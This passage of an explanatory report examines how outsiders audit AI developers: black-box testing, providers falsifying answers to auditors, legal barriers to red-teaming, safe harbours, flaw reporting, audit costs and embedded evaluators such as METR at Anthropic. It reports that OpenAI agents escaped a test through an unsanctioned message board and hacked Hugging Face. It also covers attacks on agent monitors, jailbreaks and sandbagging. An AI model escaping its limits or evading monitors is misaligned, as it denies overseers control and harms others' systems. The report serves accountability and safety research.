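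The auditor could include some questions whose real answers it already knows, perhaps from an ordinary customer's account. But with five such questions, each with an 80% chance of escaping the provider's notice, it would catch those two changes only about 2% of the time. With 50 questions, it would catch them 18% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues describe a case of a company adapting to its investigators. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent adverts in its public ad library, repeatedly run the same searches, and deleted the adverts that came up. This made the problem look smaller than it was. The case involved a search tool rather than an AI model, but an AI provider that reads an auditor's queries could do something similar.

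One proposed defence hides the auditor's choice of questions from the provider. The provider first answers a much larger set of questions and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of them by a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal which ones were taken. To pass reliably, the provider would have to falsify answers across the whole set. In simulations, this defence often roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheating provider, though the chance stayed very small for a dataset in which one group was only 8% of the total. A regulator would have to require the provider to take part.

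A company can also pass an audit honestly and then change its model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate the worst case in *Fairness Auditing*. If a model approves 30% of applicants in each of two groups of 5,000, and an auditor checks 1,000 cases, the company could keep its answers to those cases and change the others. Even if the auditor had chosen the best possible cases to check, the gap between the groups' approval rates could grow from zero to 80 percentage points. A company selling a useful product is unlikely to go that far, and the ordinary classifiers in the paper's experiments changed less than the theory allowed. Surprise tests after the audit would make such a change risky, as would cryptographic proofs like FlashProve's.

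Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by using several ordinary accounts and asking questions that resemble normal traffic. But to stop misuse, developers increasingly check identities and look for coordinated accounts, which also helps them recognise auditors. An auditor who avoids these checks may break the provider's terms of service.

### Which claims outsiders can check

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. The table assumes that the provider answers honestly, except in the row about falsified answers.

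| Claim | Access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats identical applicants alike, whatever their names | Black-box, with hundreds or thousands of queries | Covers only the names, wording and format tested |
| A hiring product treats real applicants fairly | The product itself, plus records of its decisions | A test of the underlying model can't replace this |
| Safeguards block dangerous requests | Black-box to find failures; grey-box to learn which layer failed | Finding no failure doesn't prove there are none |
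| The model would be safe without its safeguards, or in a thief's hands | A version without safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it | Auditors may still underestimate its abilities |
| The auditor's answers are genuine | Internal activations, or cryptographic proofs | Activations gave weak evidence even in small models |
| The model has no hidden objective and isn't sandbagging | Black-box finds some cases; fine-tuning, internals and training data may find more | No method is reliable yet |
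| The training data did not cause a bias | Outside-the-box: the data and training records | Weights alone may not reveal the cause |

Black-box audits are therefore most useful for disproving a company's claims. If a company says its model doesn't discriminate based on people's names, an outsider can use a few thousand queries to find differences in how it treats them, then publish the queries so others can repeat the test. An audit that finds no problem is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, especially if the company knew who was asking. Casper and colleagues want every audit report to state what access the auditors had, so that readers can judge how much weight to give such a result.

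## Who is allowed to audit, and who can afford it

Many audits need only an ordinary API account, which is often all that academics, journalists and small charities have. But they must accept the developer's terms to open an account, and those terms may forbid the test they want to run.

### Terms of service and bans

Safety testers often have to do what a company's terms prohibit. For example, testing whether a model will write hate speech requires asking it to. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that the leading companies' terms prohibited outsiders from investigating most sensitive flaws, and allowed the companies to close a researcher's account or even sue. Cohere was a partial exception, because it permitted deliberate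 attacks on its API if researchers reported the harmful results immediately.

Of the companies studied, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. The researchers found signs of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy exempted research, and got no reply.

To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The researchers withheld most details to protect the people involved, so readers can't judge how common the suspensions were or whether they were justified. They describe only one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without warning after the artist's tests suggested that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney gave no refunds, so the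 suspensions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

A ban can disrupt more than one project, because a researcher may rely on the same account for all their other work. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers therefore choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, or share their findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may also worry that criticising a company will hurt their chances of getting a job there. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes an implicit threat to ban people who reveal safety flaws.

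The evidence for this deterrent effect comes from informal conversations among the 2024 paper's authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do such research. The conversations left out people who gave up the idea, so they may understate the problem. On the other hand, the authors were campaigning for a policy change, and they acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Even a rarely enforced rule can still deter a doctoral student who fears losing access halfway through a thesis.

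### Identity, location and vetted tiers

Developers now check customers' identities more carefully, which makes independent audits harder even when the terms allow them. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so an auditor who loses a verified account can't easily replace it. Auditors also can't test anonymously through a verified account.

Access also depends on location. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a researcher there who wanted to study how it writes about local politics would have to find a collaborator abroad or go through an unofficial reseller, which might supply a different model.

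Vetted programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing exist to help defenders, so a journalist who wants to check what a model can do with weaker safeguards may not qualify.

### Legal risk

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A developer could argue that deliberately defeating a model's safeguards counts as such access. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI made a similar argument when it sought to dismiss the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

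The act also creates criminal offences. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A study of racist output, for example, may have nothing to do with security. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

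Copyright law may also put auditors at legal risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and an existing exemption protects good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to cover "trustworthiness" research on AI. They wanted to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output from generative models.

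The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) summarises the arguments over a proposed exemption from section 1201. Opponents called the proposal too broad and premature, and said its supporters hadn't explained which technical measures researchers would need to bypass. NTIA supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 didn't apply to most of the research but that certain prompts might count as circumvention, and it accepted academics' accounts of a "chilling effect".

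The Copyright Office rejected the request. It agreed that the research was important, but concluded that an exemption wouldn't help because the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

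Some of the people who wanted legal protection welcomed this reasoning. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office clarified that using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing rate limits don't by themselves violate section 1201. A researcher threatened with a lawsuit under that section could cite this. But the clarification doesn't cover researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security, and it gives no protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Opening a new account may also still breach the company's terms.

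The decision also shows that a change in copyright law could do little for auditors, since even an exemption would not restore a banned researcher's access. The next review of exemptions is already under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments on ten proposed classes.

### The safe harbour proposal

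Since many of the barriers come from the companies, Longpre and colleagues asked them to make two voluntary commitments in 2024.

Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any of its terms that conflict with the testing. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

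Under a **technical safe harbour**, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It would give reasons when it restricted an account, offer a transparent appeal and restore access if it had made a mistake. It would also run a research access programme with independent review, and could not refuse a project on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

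In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or collecting their data, and usually keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, often 90 days.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for conventional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. These generally didn't cover the flaws that most concern AI researchers, such as jailbreaks and hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so their safe harbours are weakest after a researcher publishes something embarrassing to the company, which is when the researcher most needs protection.

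OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper. Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to their proposal, but found its scope unclear. The word "academic" may also leave out journalists and small charities. Stanford HAI concluded that none of the seven companies gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

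An industry version followed two years later, in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies can adopt it voluntarily and advertise this on their HackerOne profiles. Companies that do so promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if others do. But each company still decides which of its systems the programme covers, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. The commitments described in CyberScoop are also mostly legal, so they would not necessarily protect a researcher's account.

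### Researchers chosen by the company

A company's own research programme can give an outsider clear permission to test its models, but the company decides who gets in. With support from the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) studied programmes at OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. They found that because developers controlled admission, they could favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Companies that invited outsiders to test models before release did so mainly for risks they already cared about.

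Harrington and Vermeulen also found that admission to a programme didn't guarantee useful access. Researchers often couldn't reach base models (versions not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse requests) or test filters separately from the model. No developer shared information on how people used its models. A researcher could, for example, show that a model gave bad medical advice without learning how many people had asked it for medical advice.

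OpenAI still controls much of the testing that outsiders do for it. According to CyberScoop, the company vets applicants to a network of outside testers, commissions the work and decides who does each job. Some members may contribute only five to ten hours a year. OpenAI has a separate programme for researchers who want to study subjects such as safety and misuse. These arrangements suit a company that needs an expert on a particular risk, but they don't help an outsider investigate something the company would rather not examine.

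Anthropic's disclosure policy lets researchers look for flaws without an invitation, but it seems written for people searching for a single security hole. Anthropic asks them to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. One example may be enough for that, but measuring bias takes thousands of queries because the finding is a rate. Anthropic also asks researchers to notify it before revealing a vulnerability, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to agree on the timing.

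Harrington and Vermeulen recommended subsidised access, fast appeals for researchers and better safe harbours, all of which companies could provide themselves. They turned to governments for the problem of selection, proposing a programme in which an independent body would decide who gets access. That body would need a definition of "researcher". EU copyright law recognises universities and other organisations whose main purpose is research or teaching. Harrington and Vermeulen pointed out that this definition may exclude groups that also campaign, although such groups often study AI's effects on society.

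### Reporting a flaw

An auditor who finds a flaw still has to get the right people to act on it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or couldn't tell which one to use. The table shows the four developer-run channels among the 12 systems.

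| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | 8 to 9 | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI's content reports | Safety incidents | No | 6 to 9 | No |

Three of the four accept only reports of vulnerabilities, a term from computer security. An academic who finds that a model ranks women slightly lower than men may struggle to describe this as a vulnerability. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database accept a wider range of problems, but their operators can't fix the model. The survey included no channel run by Meta or xAI.

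Many flaws affect several companies' models, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports of these flaws to their competitors, so the researcher has to contact each company separately. Reporting forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Most also lack fields for details that developers need, such as the version of the model and whether the researcher reached it through a website, an API or another company's product.

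Longpre and others had described AI flaw reporting as poorly coordinated in 2025, and FLARE-AI is their attempt to improve it. It is a single form that works as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
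2. The form asks only the further questions that fit those answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. The software produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' computers can read.
4. The researcher can download the report and send it privately, or choose developers, government agencies and databases to receive it automatically.

FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy of a report unless the researcher chooses to send one, and it doesn't require a name. Anonymity may still be hard to achieve, because if the report includes the exact prompts, a company could search its logs for the account that sent them.

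Several organisations have committed to receiving FLARE-AI reports, but nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. So far its designers have tested prototypes with security researchers, who used them to report flaws they had already found. The form saves time, which may matter a great deal to a team of two, but it gives researchers no legal protection and doesn't oblige a company to reply or fix the flaw.

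### What an audit costs

The price of an audit depends heavily on its design. A hiring audit of 8,000 queries, enough to compare two groups to within about 2 percentage points, would cost $160 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million returned. This assumes that each query contains 1,000 tokens of job advert and CV, which cost 0.8 cents to send, and that the model replies with a 300-token assessment, which costs 1.2 cents.

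Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are much more expensive. An agent's software typically resends the whole record of the task to the model at every step. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each of its 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, 500 written by the model and the rest returned by its tools, the software sends 208,000 tokens at the last step and 10.9 million over the whole task. Sending those tokens costs about $87, and the model's own writing adds $2. An auditor who runs 50 such tasks five times each pays about $22,300.

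| Audit | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias, using matched pairs | 1,100 queries | $22 |
| Hiring bias, two separate groups | 8,000 queries | $160 |
| Hiring bias, eight groups, to within 1 point | 128,000 queries | $2,560 |
| Difference in wrongful refusals between two groups | 94,000 short questions | $1,200 |
| Agent evaluation | 250 attempts of 100 steps | $22,300 |

All the costs depend on assumptions, such as that each question about refusals contains 100 tokens and gets a 300-token answer. If the model reasoned for 2,000 tokens before each answer and the developer charged for those tokens at the same rate as other output, the $160 audit would cost $800. If the developer charged a tenth of the normal price for text it had already processed, the agent evaluation would cost about $3,050. At full price, doubling the length of a task from 100 steps to 200 raises the cost of a single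 attempt from $89 to $338.

Some developers give researchers free credits. A grant of $1,000 would pay for six of the $160 hiring audits, but only 11 of the 250 agent attempts at full price. For a simple bias audit, the researcher's time will usually cost far more than the queries. Price is a serious barrier mainly for people who test agents, compare many models or repeat an audit every time a model changes. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, so researchers who test safeguards can be billed even when the model doesn't answer.

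### What the developers' offers change

Developers can point to several things they already do for outside researchers. Each removes some barriers and leaves others in place.

| Offer | Barrier it removes | Barriers it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised credits | Some or all of the price | The company chooses who gets them, and its terms still apply |
| Bug bounties | Lack of payment, and lack of permission for the tests listed | Bias and other flaws unrelated to security may not qualify |
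| Legal safe harbour | The threat of a lawsuit from that company | Bans, price, and lawsuits or prosecutions by others |
| Open-weight releases | Account bans, identity checks and the developer's API prices | The researcher needs hardware or a hosting company, and can't study the developer's closed models |

Open-weight models give researchers the most freedom, and Longpre and colleagues found that much of the independent testing in 2024 used Meta's Llama models for this reason. A researcher could attack a downloaded copy without risking an account. But even open weights can come with conditions, and Llama 2's licence let Meta withdraw permission to use the model if someone used the model's output in intellectual property litigation.

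Credits and bounties can also make researchers more dependent on the company they study, because those who will need another grant have a reason to soften their criticism. An independent body could distribute credits from several developers, so that no company would know whose work it was paying for until the results came out.

### Misusers posing as researchers

Criminals may claim to be researchers, but a company's legal safe harbour for researchers gives them little protection because it depends on what people do. Someone who used a model to rob a hospital would have broken the conditions, and the company could still sue. The threat of a breach-of-contract claim probably deters few criminals anyway.

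A technical safe harbour would be more useful to them. People who want to defeat safeguards often need many attempts, and an impostor whom the company agreed not to ban could keep trying. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose a system of registration and appeals:

1. Before starting, researchers register their names, institution, API key, timetable and the forbidden subjects they intend to test.
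2. If the company's systems flag an account, the company looks for a registration. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, the company checks that the institution is a recognised one, that the suspicious requests match the plan, and that the researcher has followed the rules on disclosure.
4. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account and explain why to the institution or the project's supervisor.
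5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within a fixed period such as 30 days. The company can ask the head of the researcher's department to confirm that the institution supports the work.

Another proposal is to let trusted universities and non-profits issue API keys to their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The proposal would move decisions about access away from the company, although the company could still refuse to work with its harshest critics.

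These checks would probably stop most casual impostors, since few have a professor willing to vouch for them. They would be less effective against someone who stole a university's key. An institution's support also doesn't prove that the research is safe. Some users Anthropic banned for risky work on viruses appear to have been genuine scientists. Longpre and colleagues themselves say that more evidence is needed on how to balance wider research against the risk of misuse.

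Registration would also be hardest for the people who already have the least access. The proposal suggests recognising universities and established research groups, so a freelance journalist would have to find one willing to act as a sponsor. A university may hesitate to sponsor someone it doesn't know if it is responsible for any misuse.

Registering an API key also tells the company which queries belong to an audit, which lets it treat them differently. An independent body could hold the registrations instead and disclose one to the company only after the company had flagged the account. The company would then learn who the auditor was, but an auditor whose queries looked like ordinary traffic might finish the audit without being identified.

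## Outside evaluators inside the companies, and what the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to show a few outside evaluators information that API users can't see, such as training records, internal test results and the opinions of staff. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. This access is the developers' most substantial answer to the complaint that nobody outside can check their claims. But the companies choose the evaluators and have kept a right to remove material from what the evaluators publish.

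### The inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the British government whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

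Nobody could have investigated the incident through an ordinary API account, because outsiders could not see the agents' test runs. Later that month METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, published a proposal for outside investigations. The proposal covered the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings, according to METR's *Updates*.

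OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the incident. They had six days to answer seven questions they had agreed on with the company, and OpenAI could redact their report. Agreeing on the questions in advance also makes unexpected findings harder to follow up, because researchers may need the company's permission to pursue a new question.

### Promises about publication

In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". A company can meet either standard and still redact a great deal, because an evaluator may be free to publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it.

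Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That month, it named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI planned to let outside groups test its models during training, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

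Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, in private, OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would expose trade secrets. The companies also worried that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

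Both precautions would make evaluations worse. Staff may speak less openly to an evaluator while a colleague listens, and a ban on working at two companies would make it harder for an evaluator to compare them. There are also few qualified evaluators to divide among the companies.

Another person told Reuters that the secrets a company most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The amount of computing power used for training is one likely example. Evaluators trying to learn why a company's models are improving faster need that figure, as do competitors trying to catch up.

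According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

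Under Anthropic's answer, newcomers such as a university group on its first assignment would get stricter terms than established evaluators, whose reputations would make interference damaging to the company.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

On October 15, two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

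Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so the company would rather show it to evaluators and have them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. It also says they should know how tests can mislead and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

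METR had already been working on one assessment for two months. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. At five days a week, this comes to nearly 140 person-days, more than seven times the maximum for the three researchers at OpenAI.

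The table shows how METR and Anthropic divided control over the assessment. It draws on METR's account of the redactions and on *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the result.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which methods to use and what to conclude | METR |
| Whether to grant each request for information | Anthropic |
| Which non-public information to remove from the report | Anthropic |
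| Whether to tell readers that Anthropic had removed something | METR |
| Whether to say that a finding depended on removed material | METR |

METR's right to disclose redactions is valuable because, without it, a reader couldn't tell a thin report from a thorough one that the company had cut.

### What METR reported in November

METR published the assessment on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this, and said it wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

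Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

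METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The benchmark scores therefore leave a wide range open, and readers can't see much of what METR used to narrow it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out. As Brinsa recounts, METR said readers had to rely on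 its judgement much more than would be ideal.

METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence. Another team with the same access might have reached a different figure, but nobody without that access can check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. That analysis would have helped readers judge whether the trend is likely to continue.

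Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to the Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. The second reason isn't purely commercial, because someone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly also has grounds to withhold details that could speed it up.

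That argument is weaker when the person asking would keep the material confidential. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Anthropic refused to give the committee the full version or the missing information. In a letter dated December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland again accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He recognises the case for not publishing the material but asks for a confidential copy by December 11. He also says Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns that AI companies put competition with each other before public safety.

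Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the full report. Unlike an evaluator who depends on the company's cooperation, a legislature can compel disclosure.

### What evaluators learn from the inside

Despite the redactions, METR disclosed information that no number of API queries would have revealed. In its August risk report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

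The difference between "roughly two" and "less than two" matters because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe. But the review considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give an early warning.

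Internal data also covers models that the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz argues that released models alone can support the case that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of internal models make that case much harder to defend. One of the most useful facts METR obtained was when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, since a model can help build its successor long before customers can use it, or even if it never goes on sale.

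Outside evaluators working inside the companies have also found security weaknesses in systems that API customers never use. In March a METR employee reported on three weeks spent attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises revealed vulnerabilities that METR described as novel.

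METR's experience also gives some support to the companies' fears about secrecy. Attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure systematically. METR published an account of both incidents and believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Still, an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, and many university departments would be easier to break into than METR.

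An evaluator chosen by a company can also criticize it publicly. In May METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions made the results weak evidence. Anthropic gave METR a private supplement for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which included the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring.

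### Objections to chosen evaluators

Critics object first to the way companies select evaluators. Experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence, and that without laws or agreed standards the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. Selection can matter even when a company doesn't pick friendly evaluators, because it may choose people who share its view of which risks are important. Among Anthropic's evaluators, METR studies AI systems that act on their own or speed up AI research, and SecureBio specialises in biological threats. Neither was brought in to check whether Claude treats job applicants fairly or whether Anthropic bans the wrong customers.

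Developers can argue that they need evaluators with rare skills and good security, and that choosing them at random would produce worse work. This is a fair reason to set entry requirements, but an independent body could apply them too. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, a prominent supporter of open models, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't choose only organisations that agree with it. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Outsiders can't repeat a test if the company has redacted the data.

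Payment is a more familiar problem, since auditors in finance also take fees from the companies they audit. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying Faculty, and that the company itself said this wasn't how evaluation should work. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. In the autumn assessment, Anthropic's free tokens were mostly used for data analysis. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably buy its own tokens. Most small evaluators couldn't afford to work unpaid for eleven weeks.

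Social ties are harder to declare than fees. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received grants in 2022 from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation's co-chief executive at the time was married to Anthropic's president. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Such ties are common in a small field. METR's criticism of the February report counts against the idea that they have made METR lenient. The ties would matter less if readers could see and judge the evidence themselves.

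The company can also end the arrangement. An evaluator with voluntary access may lose that access if it publishes something too damaging, and it knows this while it writes. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot, METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. One reader, in a comment, describes a footnote as saying that companies could leave the process silently at any time and that METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. The reader also says METR held back unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships.

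METR stands by the pilot's conclusions and calls the pilot an excellent step forward, but it wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. It has a reasonable case for making concessions, since an evaluator that refused every redaction would probably have learned nothing and had nothing to tell the public. But readers can't tell how much a particular concession kept from them. A minimum period of access and a duty to announce any early end to it would reduce the company's leverage over the evaluator. Anthropic and METR could agree to both without any new law.

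Finally, there are very few such evaluators. METR lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models since March 2023. It worked with the developer on all 12 that covered closed models, which came from OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three without company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which release their weights. Embedded evaluation gives a lot of access, but only to a handful of people, whereas safe harbours and research credits can help many researchers a little.

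In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science doesn't yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing", a problem that more evaluators wouldn't solve. Companies don't make standard claims about losing control of AI that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. Since experts may reasonably disagree about what the evidence means, Cotra wants more people to see it. Financial auditors can keep a company's accounts private and publish an opinion because their profession has rules about what that opinion means. AI evaluators don't yet have such rules, so readers learn less from an opinion published without the evidence.

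### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues also proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels differ in how much the auditors can see, how long they have and how far they must trust the company.

| Level | What the audit involves |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company |
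| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the organisation as a whole |
| AAL-3 | Deeper and more continuous access, with stronger grounds to rule out serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 roughly the best existing practice at the start of 2026 and recommended it as a baseline for frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The highest levels would need technical methods that don't exist yet, which is one reason for research on tools such as cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer.

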